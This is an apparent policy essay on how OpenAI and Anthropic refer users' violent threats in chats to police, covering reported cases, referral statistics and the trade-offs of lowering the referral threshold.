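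OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat violators, and regular checks of the thresholds its software uses for violence. The October measures add restrictions that don't depend on a referral. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them, whatever the reason for asking. People can still ask how an attack affected a community or what warning signs to look for. These limits will frustrate some historians and journalists, but OpenAI won't have to guess which users are telling the truth about their profession.

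According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information that someone could misuse if recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence. OpenAI's safety summaries already carry some of these signs from one chat to the next. OpenAI is working to apply the stricter limits to teenagers even when there is no sign of violent intent.

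### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI said on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users in three months. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or an earlier total for comparison.

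OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases, one involving cyberstalking in Florida and the other a farmer in Brazil. For two months the farmer allegedly discussed murdering his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. Police held him for 54 days, and he left custody on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

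If the dates are right, police arrested him around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The case may still show that a referral protected a child. But the objection about the missing replies is serious, because a remark can mean something different if the assistant had just proposed a crime story. A referral should include enough of both sides of the conversation for police to understand the threat.

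### Threats typed to Claude

Three referrals by Anthropic became public in the second half of 2026. In August a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts local reporting that he wrote this on a Friday afternoon and that Anthropic told San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Anthropic also banned his account. The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested or charged him.

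On 26 September a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report described by Constantin, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faced a felony charge by 30 September. She later said she used AI like a diary.

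The third user, a man in his forties in Namyangju, South Korea, was angry about one of Claude's answers and wrote on 24 November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. The Korean news article *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (Kim, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately passed his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted Korean police. The police traced him and went to his flat on 2 December while a special operations unit stood by. They found no explosives, accepted that he posed no danger and closed the case on the spot. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) calls the visit a raid, but the police described it as a check for explosives or other hazardous materials.

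The Korean visit came eight days after the message, which would have been too late if the man had meant to act the next morning. Referrals for imminent danger need a fast route to the right local police, especially abroad. The direct contacts OpenAI promised Canada could shorten the delay.

All three users wrote explicit threats, so these cases show little about how well Anthropic handles coded ones. Two of the threats were against Anthropic or its chief executive, so the company has an understandable interest in being cautious. An outside reviewer could check whether it reacts as quickly when a user threatens a former girlfriend.

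We also hear only about the cases that reach journalists. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies don't explain who decides whether to report a case, how quickly they decide, what threshold they use, or what happens to the cases Anthropic doesn't report, but doesn't argue that the company should have stayed silent.

### Should companies report more cases?

The case for a lower threshold for police referral is easiest to see after an attack. A needless police visit is unpleasant and occasionally dangerous, but failing to report someone who is planning a mass shooting can get people killed. Police may also know things the company doesn't, such as earlier calls to the same address or whether the person owns guns. Combined with what they already know, a worrying but vague chat could give them enough to act on.

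That argument is strong when reviewers are already alarmed. It weakens as the threshold for referral falls, because attacks are so rare that most of the additional referrals will concern people who would never have attacked anyone. Each referral reveals a private conversation to the police, and some go to countries where police treat political anger as a crime. Officers who are repeatedly sent to visit people who were only joking may also take later referrals less seriously.

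Users will change their behaviour too. Someone who is planning an attack can stop mentioning it, use coded language or switch to a model on his own computer. The Korean man and others who type threats in a temper probably won't take these precautions. If users know that more threats are being reported, harmless people could therefore make up a larger share of those reported over time.

Others may stop asking for help. We have little direct evidence of this for assistants, but doctors have faced a similar problem. In a 1997 experiment published in the medical journal JAMA, Carol Ford and colleagues played American teenagers recordings of a doctor's appointment. Of those who heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, 72% said they would return for another visit, compared with 62% of those who heard the doctor explain the exceptions. The teenagers were responding to an imaginary appointment,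 and some would surely have returned anyway if they were ill, but the result supports the worry that being honest about exceptions discourages some people.

Since the 1970s, many American states have required therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared states as they adopted different versions of these laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have stopped talking about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. Other differences between the states could explain part of the increase, and the finding may not apply to chatbots. Still, a duty to warn could lead to some killings if it drives dangerous people away from anyone who might calm them.

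A user who names a victim and says he has bought a gun should still expect a referral to the police, and few people would avoid seeking help because of that rule. Vague anger and violent fantasies are harder to judge. For these, a company could first have the assistant respond carefully, have a reviewer read more of the conversation, and watch for signs of preparation. It should also explain its referral rule in plain words before users confide in the assistant. With that explanation, the woman in Florida might have written the same thing, but she would have known that somebody could read it.

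### Figures that would help

The 200 referrals could result from a threshold that is too high, too low or about right. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, the first in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". As Rijo notes, it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, bans, or the number of chats it ends automatically.

Useful figures would show how many chats software flagged for violence, how many of those a person reviewed, how many the company referred to police, and how long each stage took. OpenAI could give separate figures for threats against a named person, planned mass attacks and vaguer warning signs, since a combined total can hide poor results in one group.

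Police would then have to report whether they arrested someone, took away a weapon, found a person who needed treatment, or decided there was no danger. Even then, a visit that finds no weapon may have been needless, or it may have persuaded someone to abandon a plan. An arrest doesn't prove that someone planned an attack, because in some places the threat itself is a crime.

Missed cases are harder to count. After each serious attack, police could ask the main AI companies whether the attacker had an account, whether software had flagged it and what reviewers had decided. OpenAI learned about the second Tumbler Ridge account only because it had a name to search for. Routine checks would show how often companies had a warning and didn't pass it on, and how often there was nothing to find.

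To estimate how many more accounts OpenAI would refer to police under looser criteria, independent reviewers could judge a few hundred closed cases from mid-2025, including the Tumbler Ridge account, under both the old and new rules, without knowing what happened later. Most people would probably accept the new rules if reviewers using them referred the Tumbler Ridge account and five others. If they referred 150 others, OpenAI's statement that it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account would be much less reassuring.
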